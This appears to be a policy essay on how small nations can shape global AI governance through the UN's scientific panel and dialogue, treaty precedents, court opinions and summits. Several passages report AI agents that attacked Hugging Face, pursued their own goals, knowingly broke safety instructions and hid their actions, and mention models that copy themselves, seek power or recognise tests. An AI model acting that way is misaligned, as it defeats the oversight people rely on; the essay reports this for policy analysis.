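In September 2024, governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy, to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. They did not settle who would sit on the panel, what it could say or what the dialogue should lead to. That November, the president of the General Assembly asked the UN ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica to co-facilitate consultations on these questions, and they held the first on 17 January 2025 (Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations*, 2025).

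The ambassadors, Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor Gómez Hernández of Spain, explained in a February letter that they began with a paper containing only the points on which they saw broad agreement (United Nations, 2025). They told United Nations delegations in a June letter that a later draft combined member states' edits with their own compromises. Writing the compromises gave them real influence, since a government that disliked one had to argue against existing text. But they could not keep a provision that an important government refused to accept.

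In their first draft, in March 2025, the two ambassadors proposed a committee of 20 experts and an advisory committee of 40 that the Assembly would elect, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* by CADE, a civil-society project that follows digital diplomacy. By May they had merged these into one panel of 40. In June they made further cuts and, as CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes, specified that the panel's report must be non-prescriptive. On 26 August the UN General Assembly adopted the final text, its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), without a vote.

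| | Earlier drafts, 2025 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the panel | A committee of 20, half of them elected by states (May) | The Secretary-General recommends 40 people and the Assembly appoints them |
| Reports to the Assembly | Twice a year, to a special plenary on AI (May) | Updates up to twice a year, in an ordinary plenary |
| Secretariat | Three named UN bodies (May) | Whatever support the Secretary-General can arrange within existing resources |
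| Military AI | No explicit exclusion before late June | Excluded |
| Negotiated result | A resolution on AI governance (June), then a declaration (July) | "Common understandings" on priority areas |

Some of these cuts probably did no harm. An appointment committee with half its members elected by states would have given the regional groups another set of seats to bargain over, and the Secretary-General could work faster without it. The exclusion of military AI was a larger concession. In June, the UN General Assembly's third draft of *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) stated only that the resolution focused on non-military AI. The fourth draft, in July, applied that limit to all the work of the panel and the Dialogue. The panel therefore cannot assess the use of AI in nuclear command, but it can still study loss of control, engineered pathogens and criminal hacking.

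The most damaging change was to what the Dialogue would produce. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* shows that as late as 17 July governments were due to negotiate a declaration on AI governance. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) put that draft under a silence procedure, which meant it would count as accepted unless someone objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. The Assembly adopted a weaker text almost six weeks later, so at least one government presumably objected. Civil-society groups had also argued against a negotiated result in April, in Derechos Digitales' *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). Governments often negotiate texts without campaigners, who can speak in an open discussion.

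The panel that survived has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They summarise existing research in one report a year and may add shorter briefs on single subjects. They have no right to inspect a model or demand data from a company. The Dialogue meets once a year for at most two days. Neither body has a budget of its own, so both depend partly on voluntary contributions.

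The United States had let the resolution pass, but this did not commit it to much. The Assembly had to vote to appoint the panel's members in February 2026, and the United States was one of very few countries to vote against the appointments. They went through because they needed only a majority.

### What the scientific panel has found

The panel's members come from 37 countries, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The UN selected them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the EIN Presswire release *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

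The UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 warns of catastrophic harm and also describes the situation of most small countries. Many governments cannot evaluate the most advanced models independently, and existing safety tools often rely on limited test data that companies choose to disclose, as summarised in The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. Ressa told reporters that the panel included a finding only if it had broad scientific support. This rule will make the report hard for governments to dismiss as alarmist, but it also excludes risks on which scientists still disagree, including several of the worst.

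The panel's first brief on a single subject was more pointed. It examined the attack on Hugging Face and appeared on 21 September, about two months later. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the argument. Researchers had long thought that loss of control would require an AI system to have a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that let it do so. In Bengio's words, all three "came together in a real system, not a laboratory".

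The panel's immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were not keeping up with what the models can do. Its more serious lesson was that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they are doing. If so, a safeguard that works today may fail once an agent understands it well enough to plan around it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

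A foreign ministry with no AI laboratory to consult can use such a brief. Its diplomats can cite a body that all UN members agreed to create instead of an American company or a campaign group. They cannot cite the panel in support of a particular law, because its mandate forbids prescriptions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, declined to recommend policies in July because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Governments have to turn the findings into proposals themselves, and a small country can do that as well as a large one.

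### The first Global Dialogue in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries came to the first session on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 companies, charities and other organisations also took part. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. For many governments, it was the first international meeting on AI they had joined on equal terms. Natorski's *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that only a few states take part continuously in the most important international work on AI.

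Safety was on the agenda but did not dominate it. Before the session, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, computing power and institutions, while most other groups put safety first. The co-chairs' summary, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces in short form, lists four areas of growing agreement:

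- AI's promise for development, weighed against its risks
- the gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills
- human rights and the protection of children
- the need for international cooperation

None of these mentions biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control. In *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), published on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, three legal scholars compared the statements delegations had submitted. They found no common view of human rights, which the Group of 77 did not mention, and very little about where governments might deal with threats to peace and security. They thought only one recurring theme, universal access to the technology, could lead to commitments.

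Some participants consider talk of frontier risks a distraction. CCG and GNI (2026), an Indian research centre and an international human-rights coalition, asked the organisers to look beyond nuclear and biological dangers and give priority to cybersecurity, human rights and democracy. A government whose citizens lack reliable electricity has good reason to ask first for computing power and training. A small nation that cares about catastrophic risk is more likely to win such governments over by linking that risk to capacity-building than by telling them their priorities are wrong. Capacity-building can include training people to test models and investigate incidents, which countries need for ordinary fraud and hacking as well as for rarer disasters.

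The next session, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, matters more than the first. Under the 2025 resolution, its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments and agree on the "common understandings" that replaced the planned declaration. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea were appointed co-chairs in October. They will probably hear many proposals about access to AI, but few about dangerous models unless some governments prepare them. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) suggests a common framework for evaluating frontier models, which the Dialogue would develop with the scientific panel. A small group of countries could take up this proposal.

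### The Forum of Small States

Singapore founded the Forum of Small States in 1992 as an informal group at the UN, mainly for countries with fewer than ten million people. It now has more than a hundred members, enough to win most votes in the General Assembly, but they don't vote as a bloc because countries like Iceland, Jamaica and Bahrain have little in common besides their size. Members use the group to exchange information, arrange briefings with senior officials and get to know one another, so a diplomat who needs co-sponsors from several continents knows whom to ask.

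In September 2024, Singapore and Rwanda launched the *AI Playbook for Small States* through the forum. It collects members' experience with national AI strategies, including how they coped with shortages of money, data and trained people. Officials with few staff can draw on it when writing their own strategies, instead of using handbooks written for governments with whole AI departments. The playbook is mostly about using and governing AI at home, so it is much less help in deciding whether to support a clause on testing frontier models.

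The forum could fill that gap with little extra work if its members agreed to share the monitoring. One country could follow the scientific panel, another the Dialogue and a third the technical standards bodies, and each could send the others a two-page note before every negotiation. Ten ministries with three officials each could together cover work that is too much for one such ministry. Members would not need a common position, but they would need to trust each other to write fair notes. A country could contribute by writing the first few notes itself.

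### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

On 22 September 2025, Maria Ressa announced in a speech at the UN a call for international "red lines" that would prohibit certain uses of AI and certain behaviour by AI systems. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) lists more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations in support, including ten Nobel laureates and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The supporters wanted governments to agree on the red lines and have robust means of enforcing them by the end of 2026.

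The organisers did not say what the lines should be. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* points out that an earlier statement, signed by many of the same people, was more specific, proposing bans on AI systems that copy themselves without permission, seek power, carry out cyberattacks on their own or hide their abilities during tests. Senior Chinese scientists also signed that statement. *Transformer* nevertheless expected little concrete action, mainly because the American government was opposed.

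With a few weeks left, governments are nowhere near meeting the deadline. Red lines have gained some official standing, because Secretary-General Guterres named them among his four priorities in Geneva, according to IISD. But the co-chairs' summary, the Finnish–Norwegian appeal, the Paris Call, and the American and Chinese statements on their dialogue do not prohibit any kind of AI system. The closest governments have come is the understanding between Trump and Xi on military decisions, which does not cover what companies may build. Ressa and Bengio both signed the call for red lines, but the panel they now lead is not allowed to recommend them.

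The campaigners cite international agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents, but the cloning negotiations did not produce a treaty. France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning people in 2001. Costa Rica then led a large group of countries that wanted to ban the cloning of human embryos for research too. Almost every government opposed cloning a person, but they could not agree on whether to ban research cloning as well. In 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Governments that support "red lines" for AI may disagree in the same way once they have a specific text to consider.

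A small nation could draft a single narrow resolution for the General Assembly. It might propose, for example, that no developer should run a model able to copy itself to outside computers unless independent experts have checked the measures that contain it. The draft would have to define copying, containment and independence. The first version would certainly have faults, but its specific wording would give other governments something to correct, which a slogan would not. Because the Assembly can adopt resolutions by vote, an American refusal would not stop this one from passing, although the resolution would then lose most of its effect on American companies.

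### Why governments bother with decisions that do not bind

Only the Security Council can make decisions that bind all states, and the United States and China are among the five permanent members that can veto them. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so any nine of the Council's fifteen members can put AI on its agenda. Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia, all signatories of the September appeal, hold elected seats this year. Each elected member presides over the Council for a month at least once in its two-year term. That month, it can hold an open debate on a theme it chooses, though the debate would not restrain AI companies.

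Even non-binding agreement is difficult among so many states. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that Annalena Baerbock, who presided over the Assembly until September, said in Geneva that it was "almost impossible". The AI powers are also forming their own groups. Tanner and colleagues note that 29 countries have signed an agreement to set up a Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization, while 34 joined an American statement on AI and economic growth in June. Small countries may not have to choose between these groups and the UN. Costa Rica and El Salvador both joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on chip supply chains, the same summer that El Salvador co-chaired the Dialogue.

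Supporters of the UN process reply that governments need shared facts and a regular place to meet before they can agree on anything binding. Climate policy partly supports this. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, published its first report in 1990, and governments adopted the UN climate convention two years later. The science made a treaty possible, but the treaty did not stop emissions from rising for decades afterwards. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), thinks cooperation on AI can require even less. In GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), he supports a light compact in which states would agree on definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and ways to respond together.

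The reply is convincing about the panel, which has already given every government an assessment that most could not have produced themselves. It is weaker for the Dialogue. Governments could not respond to an emergency through a meeting held once a year on fixed dates, and the session held in the same month as the attack on Hugging Face produced no procedure for responding to another attack. The Dialogue also may not last. The 2025 resolution lets the Assembly reconsider both bodies in the session that opens in September 2027, and Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a July discussion understood the Dialogue's mandate to cover only one more meeting.

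That review is a good target for a small nation because governments will be rewriting the mandate anyway and can do so by majority vote, without American consent. A country could ask for the panel to have a small permanent staff and a standard way to request information from developers, and for it to publish any refusals. It could also propose that the Dialogue's co-chairs call a special online session when the panel judges an incident serious enough. A few states could draft both changes in 2027 with two officials' time and a modest voluntary contribution. If they wait until the review opens, they will compete with every other government that wants something added.

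## Starting a treaty or court case without the great powers

General Assembly resolutions on AI are not binding, but on other issues small states have helped bring about treaties and a court opinion. Ireland started the diplomacy that led to the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Norway and Austria helped to ban landmines and cluster munitions without American or Russian support. Vanuatu, a Pacific country of about 330,000 people, got the International Court of Justice to set out states' legal obligations to each other on climate change. The great powers welcomed some of these efforts and fought others, which affected the results.

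### Ireland and the spread of nuclear weapons

Ireland had belonged to the UN for less than three years when its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, raised the spread of nuclear weapons in the General Assembly in October 1958. Only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then had such weapons. Aiken proposed a committee to study what would happen if more countries acquired them. When delegates voted on the paragraph of his draft resolution about the danger, 37 supported it and none opposed it, but 44 abstained, including most of America's allies. Aiken withdrew the draft and returned with a reworded one a year later.

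The 1959 version passed by 68 votes to none, with 12 abstentions. This time the Soviet bloc abstained, because the text would have let the United States keep nuclear weapons in allied countries as long as it controlled them. The 1960 version passed by 68 to none, with 26 abstentions. The Soviet Union supported it, but the United States did not. On 4 December 1961, the Assembly approved a version that both could accept. Countries with nuclear weapons would promise not to hand over control of them or the information needed to make them, and all other countries would promise not to make or acquire them.

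The United States and the Soviet Union built the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty around this exchange. They submitted identical drafts in 1967, governments began signing in July 1968, and the treaty took effect in March 1970, with international inspectors to check civil nuclear plants. Almost every country has joined. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s; nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

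Nobody can say how much of this restraint is due to the treaty. American security guarantees also gave West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb, and American pressure stopped programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. The treaty did little to restrain the countries that already had weapons. The world's stockpile grew from roughly 40,000 warheads in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986, and fell to around 12,000 mainly because the Cold War ended. The treaty's latest review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

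Ireland's share is smaller still, since neither superpower wanted West Germany to have the bomb and the two would probably have negotiated something without Aiken. He did give them a formula nearly six years before they submitted their drafts, and a series of votes that showed how many countries would accept it.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

Norway and Austria worked toward a ban on antipersonnel mines without the great powers' agreement. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, already had rules on landmines, but its members decide by consensus, and in 1996 they could agree only on modest improvements. In October of that year, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every willing government to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban.

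Austria wrote the first draft of the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Norway hosted the final negotiation in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that let two-thirds of the delegations outvote the rest. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a long delay. The other delegations refused, so the United States stayed out. In December, 122 countries signed. Campaigners and mine-clearance groups took part throughout, bringing survivors to the talks and providing field data that few foreign ministries had.

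Ten years later, Norway ran the process itself. In November 2006, members of the 1980 convention failed to agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets, many of which lie unexploded for years. Norway invited interested governments to Oslo the following February, and 46 of them agreed to finish a treaty by the end of 2008. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and the charity Norwegian People's Aid also helped examine a bomblet whose makers claimed that about one in a hundred failed to explode, and found that about one in ten had failed in southern Lebanon. This weakened the argument that better engineering would make a ban unnecessary. In May 2008, 107 countries adopted the treaty in Dublin. Britain had arrived hoping to keep some of its cluster munitions but agreed to give them up in the last week.

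Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and members of the cluster-munition treaty have destroyed all the stocks they declared, about 1.5 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets. These figures are the most reliable because the treaties required members to destroy their stocks and report doing so. The casualty figures are harder to interpret. Researchers recorded about 9,200 deaths and injuries from mines and other explosive remnants in 1999, about 3,500 in 2013 and more than 6,000 in 2024. Part of the fall came from the end of wars in countries such as Angola, and much of the later rise came from new wars and from improvised mines laid by armed groups that are not bound by any treaty.

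The treaties may also have influenced countries that didn't join. The United States hardly used antipersonnel mines between the 1991 Gulf War and 2024, when it sent some to Ukraine. However, it had already stopped exporting them in 1992, before there was a treaty against them. The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, Textron, ended production in 2016 after export restrictions and pressure from investors. Russia faced less such pressure and has used both weapons extensively in Ukraine.

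That war has also driven members out of the landmine treaty. In December 2025, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (United Nations, 2025) recorded 159 votes for a resolution supporting the treaty, with only Russia against, "amid reports of several countries intending to withdraw". Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left that month, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. Finland left eight months before it asked the world to control frontier AI. Its 1,300-kilometre border with Russia gave it a reason to leave that most members lack. Governments can easily keep a promise to give up something they don't need, but Finland's decision shows how quickly a neighbour can create the need.

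### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

Supporters of a nuclear ban copied the landmine campaign. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear explosion would do to people. In December 2016, the General Assembly voted by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to negotiate a ban. Norway, a NATO member, did not attend the negotiations, although its conference had helped to start them. On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Singapore abstained, and the Netherlands, the only NATO member taking part, voted against.

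According to the United Nations, 95 states had signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and 74 had become parties by October 2025. That December, the UN General Assembly backed it by 119 votes to 45. No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined. The total number of warheads has fallen since 2017 because the United States and Russia have continued to dismantle old ones, though China's arsenal has more than doubled. A few banks and pension funds have cited the treaty when dropping companies that make nuclear weapons, but there is no sign that it has led any state to dismantle warheads.

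Members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons gave up almost nothing by joining, because nearly all of them had already renounced nuclear weapons under the older Non-Proliferation Treaty. That made the ban quick to negotiate, but it also meant the ban changed little. Supporters never expected the nuclear powers to join soon. They wanted to stigmatize the weapons over decades. That plan is defensible for nuclear weapons, which governments have kept for eighty years, but it is poorly suited to AI, which changes every few months.

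### Vanuatu's question to the court

In 2019, a group of law students in Vanuatu suggested asking the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, about climate change. The General Assembly can ask the Court for an advisory opinion, a statement of what the law is, with only a majority vote. Palau had tried this a few years earlier but dropped it under American pressure. Vanuatu's government took up the students' proposal in 2021, gathered a drafting group of 18 countries from several continents, and spent more than a year on the wording of the request. By 29 March 2023 the request had 132 co-sponsors, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote.

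The Court heard 96 states and 11 organisations in December 2024 and answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. It found that customary law, as well as climate treaties, requires states to use all the means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that leaves the Paris Agreement is still bound by customary law. The judges added that a state may be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions, and may have to compensate others if the link between its conduct and their losses is clear enough.

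An advisory opinion is not binding, and it is too early to look for an effect on emissions. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026 despite the opinion. The opinion's influence will come mainly through national courts, where lawyers can cite it against governments and companies. That influence will always be hard to separate from the effect of cheaper solar power or a change of government.

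Someone could ask the Court a similar question about AI, such as what a state must do to stop companies on its territory from causing serious harm abroad with advanced models. The Court could start from its 1949 ruling in the Corfu Channel case that no state may knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. The finding on private emitters is even more useful, since private companies build nearly all frontier models. Unlike a treaty, an opinion applies the law to the United States and China whether or not they take part.

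Asking the International Court of Justice for an opinion risks getting a bad answer. In 1994, the UN General Assembly asked the Court whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. In 1996 the judges split seven to seven on the central point, and the president's casting vote produced an opinion that left open whether it could be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence. Nuclear-armed states have cited that gap ever since. On AI, the judges would also have less settled science to rely on than they had on climate, where governments had approved decades of assessments line by line. The UN's AI panel has published for less than a year and leaves out risks on which researchers disagree.

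Suing the United States or China directly is less promising, because the Court can hear such a case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction. The Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, brought cases against all nine nuclear-armed states in 2014. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in general, so only those three cases went forward, and the Court dismissed them in 2016.

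### Autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons are the closest example in AI of this kind of treaty-making. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that diplomats define these as weapons that select and attack targets by themselves once a person activates them. That person may not know what the weapon will hit, or when. A remotely piloted drone does not qualify if its operator chooses the targets and when to attack them, and some weapons qualify without using AI.

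Members of the 1980 convention have discussed these weapons for more than a decade. In 2023 Austria, with about nine million people, took the matter to the General Assembly as well, where Russia could not block it. *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) reports that Austria and 43 other states introduced the first resolution. The draft of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) names 21 sponsors. At least twelve have fewer than ten million people, including Costa Rica, Ireland, Kiribati and New Zealand.

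| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly | American vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | for |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | for |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | against |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | due in December | against |

The First Committee, in which every UN member state sits, votes on disarmament resolutions before the full General Assembly does. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists only Belarus, North Korea and Russia as opponents of the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons. The United States and Israel joined them in 2025. Support has stayed high for four years, but the United States, which has the most advanced military AI, has moved from supporting the resolutions to opposing them.

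Austria asked for a little more each time. The 2024 resolution set up informal talks in New York (Klare, 2024, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*), which were open to countries outside the convention. The 2025 text called on the convention's members to finish the elements of an instrument with a view to negotiations, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. The 2026 version urged states to negotiate rules, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

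The Netherlands and South Korea tried a gentler approach to military AI as a whole. At the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call for responsible use. China did not endorse the longer text from the Seoul summit in 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of about 85 governments signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them. GCSP credits the process with declarations on the central role of human control, but the United States and China, whose support mattered most, dropped out as the texts became more specific.

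In December 2025, 118 countries voted at the United Nations for a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. Eleven months later, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI. Governments sometimes agree with a rival to measures they would reject if a majority of countries proposed them. Showing that the UN votes contributed to the Shenzhen agreement would require evidence from inside the two governments.

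### The November 2026 review conference

The convention's 128 members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the elements their experts had drafted. The Netherlands, which chaired the expert group, had been revising the text since 2024. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) lists more than 70 states as willing to negotiate on that basis. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start negotiating. The United States had suggested a five-year process towards a non-binding text, according to Excélsior, while campaigners wanted a treaty within a year.

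The conference ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and that delegates spent hours on a few words. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. Members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may recommend whether it should be binding.

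Nations agreed to extend UN talks on AI killer robots. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026), while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result significant because a binding treaty remains possible. Both are right, but the members will again decide by consensus in 2028, so any of them could block whatever the experts recommend.

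The landmine and cluster-munition campaigns left the convention after a disappointing conference, and some observers and former officers now suggest doing the same. It will be harder this time because a two-year mandate gives cautious governments a reason to wait, which they would not have had if the conference had collapsed. Countries near Russia may also be reluctant to renounce weapons they expect to need. Poland, Romania, Ukraine and the three Baltic states abstained on Austria's resolution in 2024.

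### What the successful treaties had in common

Four conditions seem to have mattered in these cases: people could see the harm, negotiators could define what they were regulating, most members could comply easily, and the great powers either gained something or cared about their reputations.

| | Visible harm | Definable object | Cheap for most members | Great powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | yes | yes | mostly | gained |
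| Landmines and cluster munitions | yes | yes | yes, until war came close | some cared about their reputation |
| Nuclear ban | yes | yes | yes | neither gained nor gave way |
| Autonomous weapons | in some wars | disputed at the edges | not for states expecting war | mostly opposed |
| Frontier AI | little so far | only by proxy | yes, without developers | might gain from part of it |

The nuclear ban met the first three conditions but has not changed any arsenal. A treaty can therefore be created without meeting the fourth condition, but it will probably not restrain the great powers.

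Campaigners do not yet have victims of frontier AI whom they could bring to a conference. The agents that attacked Hugging Face damaged computer systems and weakened trust, and people find it hard to picture a loss of control that has not happened. Aiken had a similar difficulty in 1958 when he warned about bombs that other countries had not yet built, but people could picture the harm because they knew what had happened to Hiroshima.

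Advanced AI is harder to define in a treaty than a landmine. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty covers mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", and that wording still works because mines have not changed much. A limit on training computation is as easy to write, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. A limit on capability is more closely tied to the danger, but it depends on tests that a model may recognise as tests. Negotiators could instead regulate an act, as a resolution on self-copying models would, but they would have to avoid banning useful agents.

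A small nation with no frontier developer gives up nothing by complying with a treaty, so many would sign without changing any company's behaviour. Members would make a sacrifice if they promised not to buy models from developers that break the rules, but far fewer would sign because that promise raises trade issues and the prospect of retaliation.

The most hopeful part of the comparison is that the United States and China both fear that criminals or terrorists will obtain a model that helps with biological weapons or hacking. Under a draft in Aiken's style, states with frontier developers might agree to protect their most dangerous models from theft and not release them openly, while all other states would agree not to build such models without inspection. Both powers could gain from that, though China would have to give up more because its companies release many of their models openly.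 Poorer countries would object that the bargain freezes the lead of two nations. To address the same complaint, the Non-Proliferation Treaty included a right to peaceful nuclear energy and a promise to pursue disarmament, but many members think the nuclear powers have broken that promise. An AI treaty would need to offer access to safe models early, in terms that governments could check.

### A framework convention for AI

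Another design would leave the difficult clauses for later. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a treaty like the one for the ozone layer, in which states first accept general duties and then negotiate binding protocols one at a time. The treaty would cover sharing AI's benefits, reducing global risks and making legitimate decisions about its future. It would create a regular conference of members but leave most other institutions to the protocols, so that governments could sign quickly.

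The first protocol would deal with weapons made or improved with AI and with loss of control. Its central duty is that no state may allow, anywhere under its effective control, an AI system that poses an unacceptable risk to the world's safety. Systems would fall into four tiers:

- Systems with negligible risk would need no common rules.
- For manageable risk, developers and users would need a national licence that meets common standards, for example on outside safety tests and on protection against theft.
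- Systems with higher but tolerable risk could run only in a joint international laboratory, to remove the pressure to cut corners in a race.
- Nobody could develop a system with unacceptable risk until better safety measures brought the risk down.

Politicians would decide how much risk to tolerate, and scientists would estimate how much a given system poses. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point to nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to stay below one in 10,000 per year. Engineers can estimate that chance from the failure rates of pumps and valves. No one can yet calculate a comparable number for a new AI model, so the tiers would depend on judgement, and developers would dispute decisions to send their models to the joint laboratory.

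Small nations are well suited to the general stage. They could draft the framework, supply a neutral chair and bring in governments that care more about access than about danger, since the treaty covers both. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group adopt the safety protocol first, though they want it to apply everywhere eventually.

Earlier frameworks have had mixed success. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years after the ozone convention, but the first climate protocol with binding targets, agreed at Kyoto in 1997, took five years, and the United States never ratified it. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, which countries outside Europe may also join, lets each government decide how to apply it to private companies. A similar clause in a safety protocol would exempt almost everyone who builds frontier models. Small states drafting a framework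 should therefore specify from the start that its duties cover private developers and that members will begin negotiating the first protocol by a fixed date.

### Whether it helps if the AI powers stay out

A treaty without the United States and China would not restrain any of the current developers of the most capable models. It could even do harm if it led voters to believe that governments had dealt with the problem, or if the campaign took up the time of the few diplomats who could have worked on incident reporting or tests. Critics can point to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which only states without such weapons joined. The nuclear-armed states opposed it and kept their arsenals.

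Supporters reply that treaties also influence outsiders and that some outsiders join later. France and China stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty at first but joined in 1992. The American company Textron stopped making cluster munitions although the United States had not given them up. AI companies may be easier to influence than arms manufacturers, since they sell to the public, compete for a small number of researchers and have told the UN Security Council that they want common standards. A treaty that stated those standards precisely would make it harder for the companies to endorse them without following them.

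A treaty started without the great powers can still influence them, but slowly. France and China took 24 years to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the American manufacturer Textron stopped making cluster munitions eight years after the Dublin conference. If dangerous AI models arrive within five years, a norm that takes twenty years to spread will come too late. Such a treaty would help more if AI progress slows or if a serious incident makes the great powers willing to sign.

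Members could still ban dangerous development on their own territory. This would have little effect now, because most of the computing power is in the United States. It would matter more if American rules tightened and companies looked for a country with cheap electricity and light regulation. The Emirates, which signed the September appeal, is building very large data centres for American firms, and several Nordic countries are competing for similar projects. It would be easier to get such hosts to accept a binding rule now, before the companies need them, than later.

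A small nation could begin with the legal work for an advisory opinion. Vanuatu showed that a very poor country can lead such a campaign, and a few international lawyers could find out within a year whether there is a question the Court would probably answer well. The same lawyers could draft the clause on hosting. Launching a full treaty would take a foreign ministry several years, and it makes sense only if at least one of the two AI powers might eventually want to sign the text. Both superpowers accepted Aiken's fourth attempt.

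## Hosting summits, private talks and institutions

Small states can use treaties and court cases to act without the great powers, but they can also try to bring those powers together as hosts. A host gives American and Chinese officials, companies or scientists a place to meet, and hopes to influence what they discuss. The meeting can be a two-day public summit or a closed workshop, and some countries also house organisations for decades. Switzerland, with about nine million people, will host the next global AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Singapore has twice gathered researchers from the United States and China to agree on what safety research the world needs.

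### What a host does

A host picks the subject, sends the invitations and writes the first draft of any declaration. Guests cannot easily reverse these choices. When Britain invited China to the first AI summit in 2023, members of Britain's governing party objected, but no other government could withdraw the invitation.

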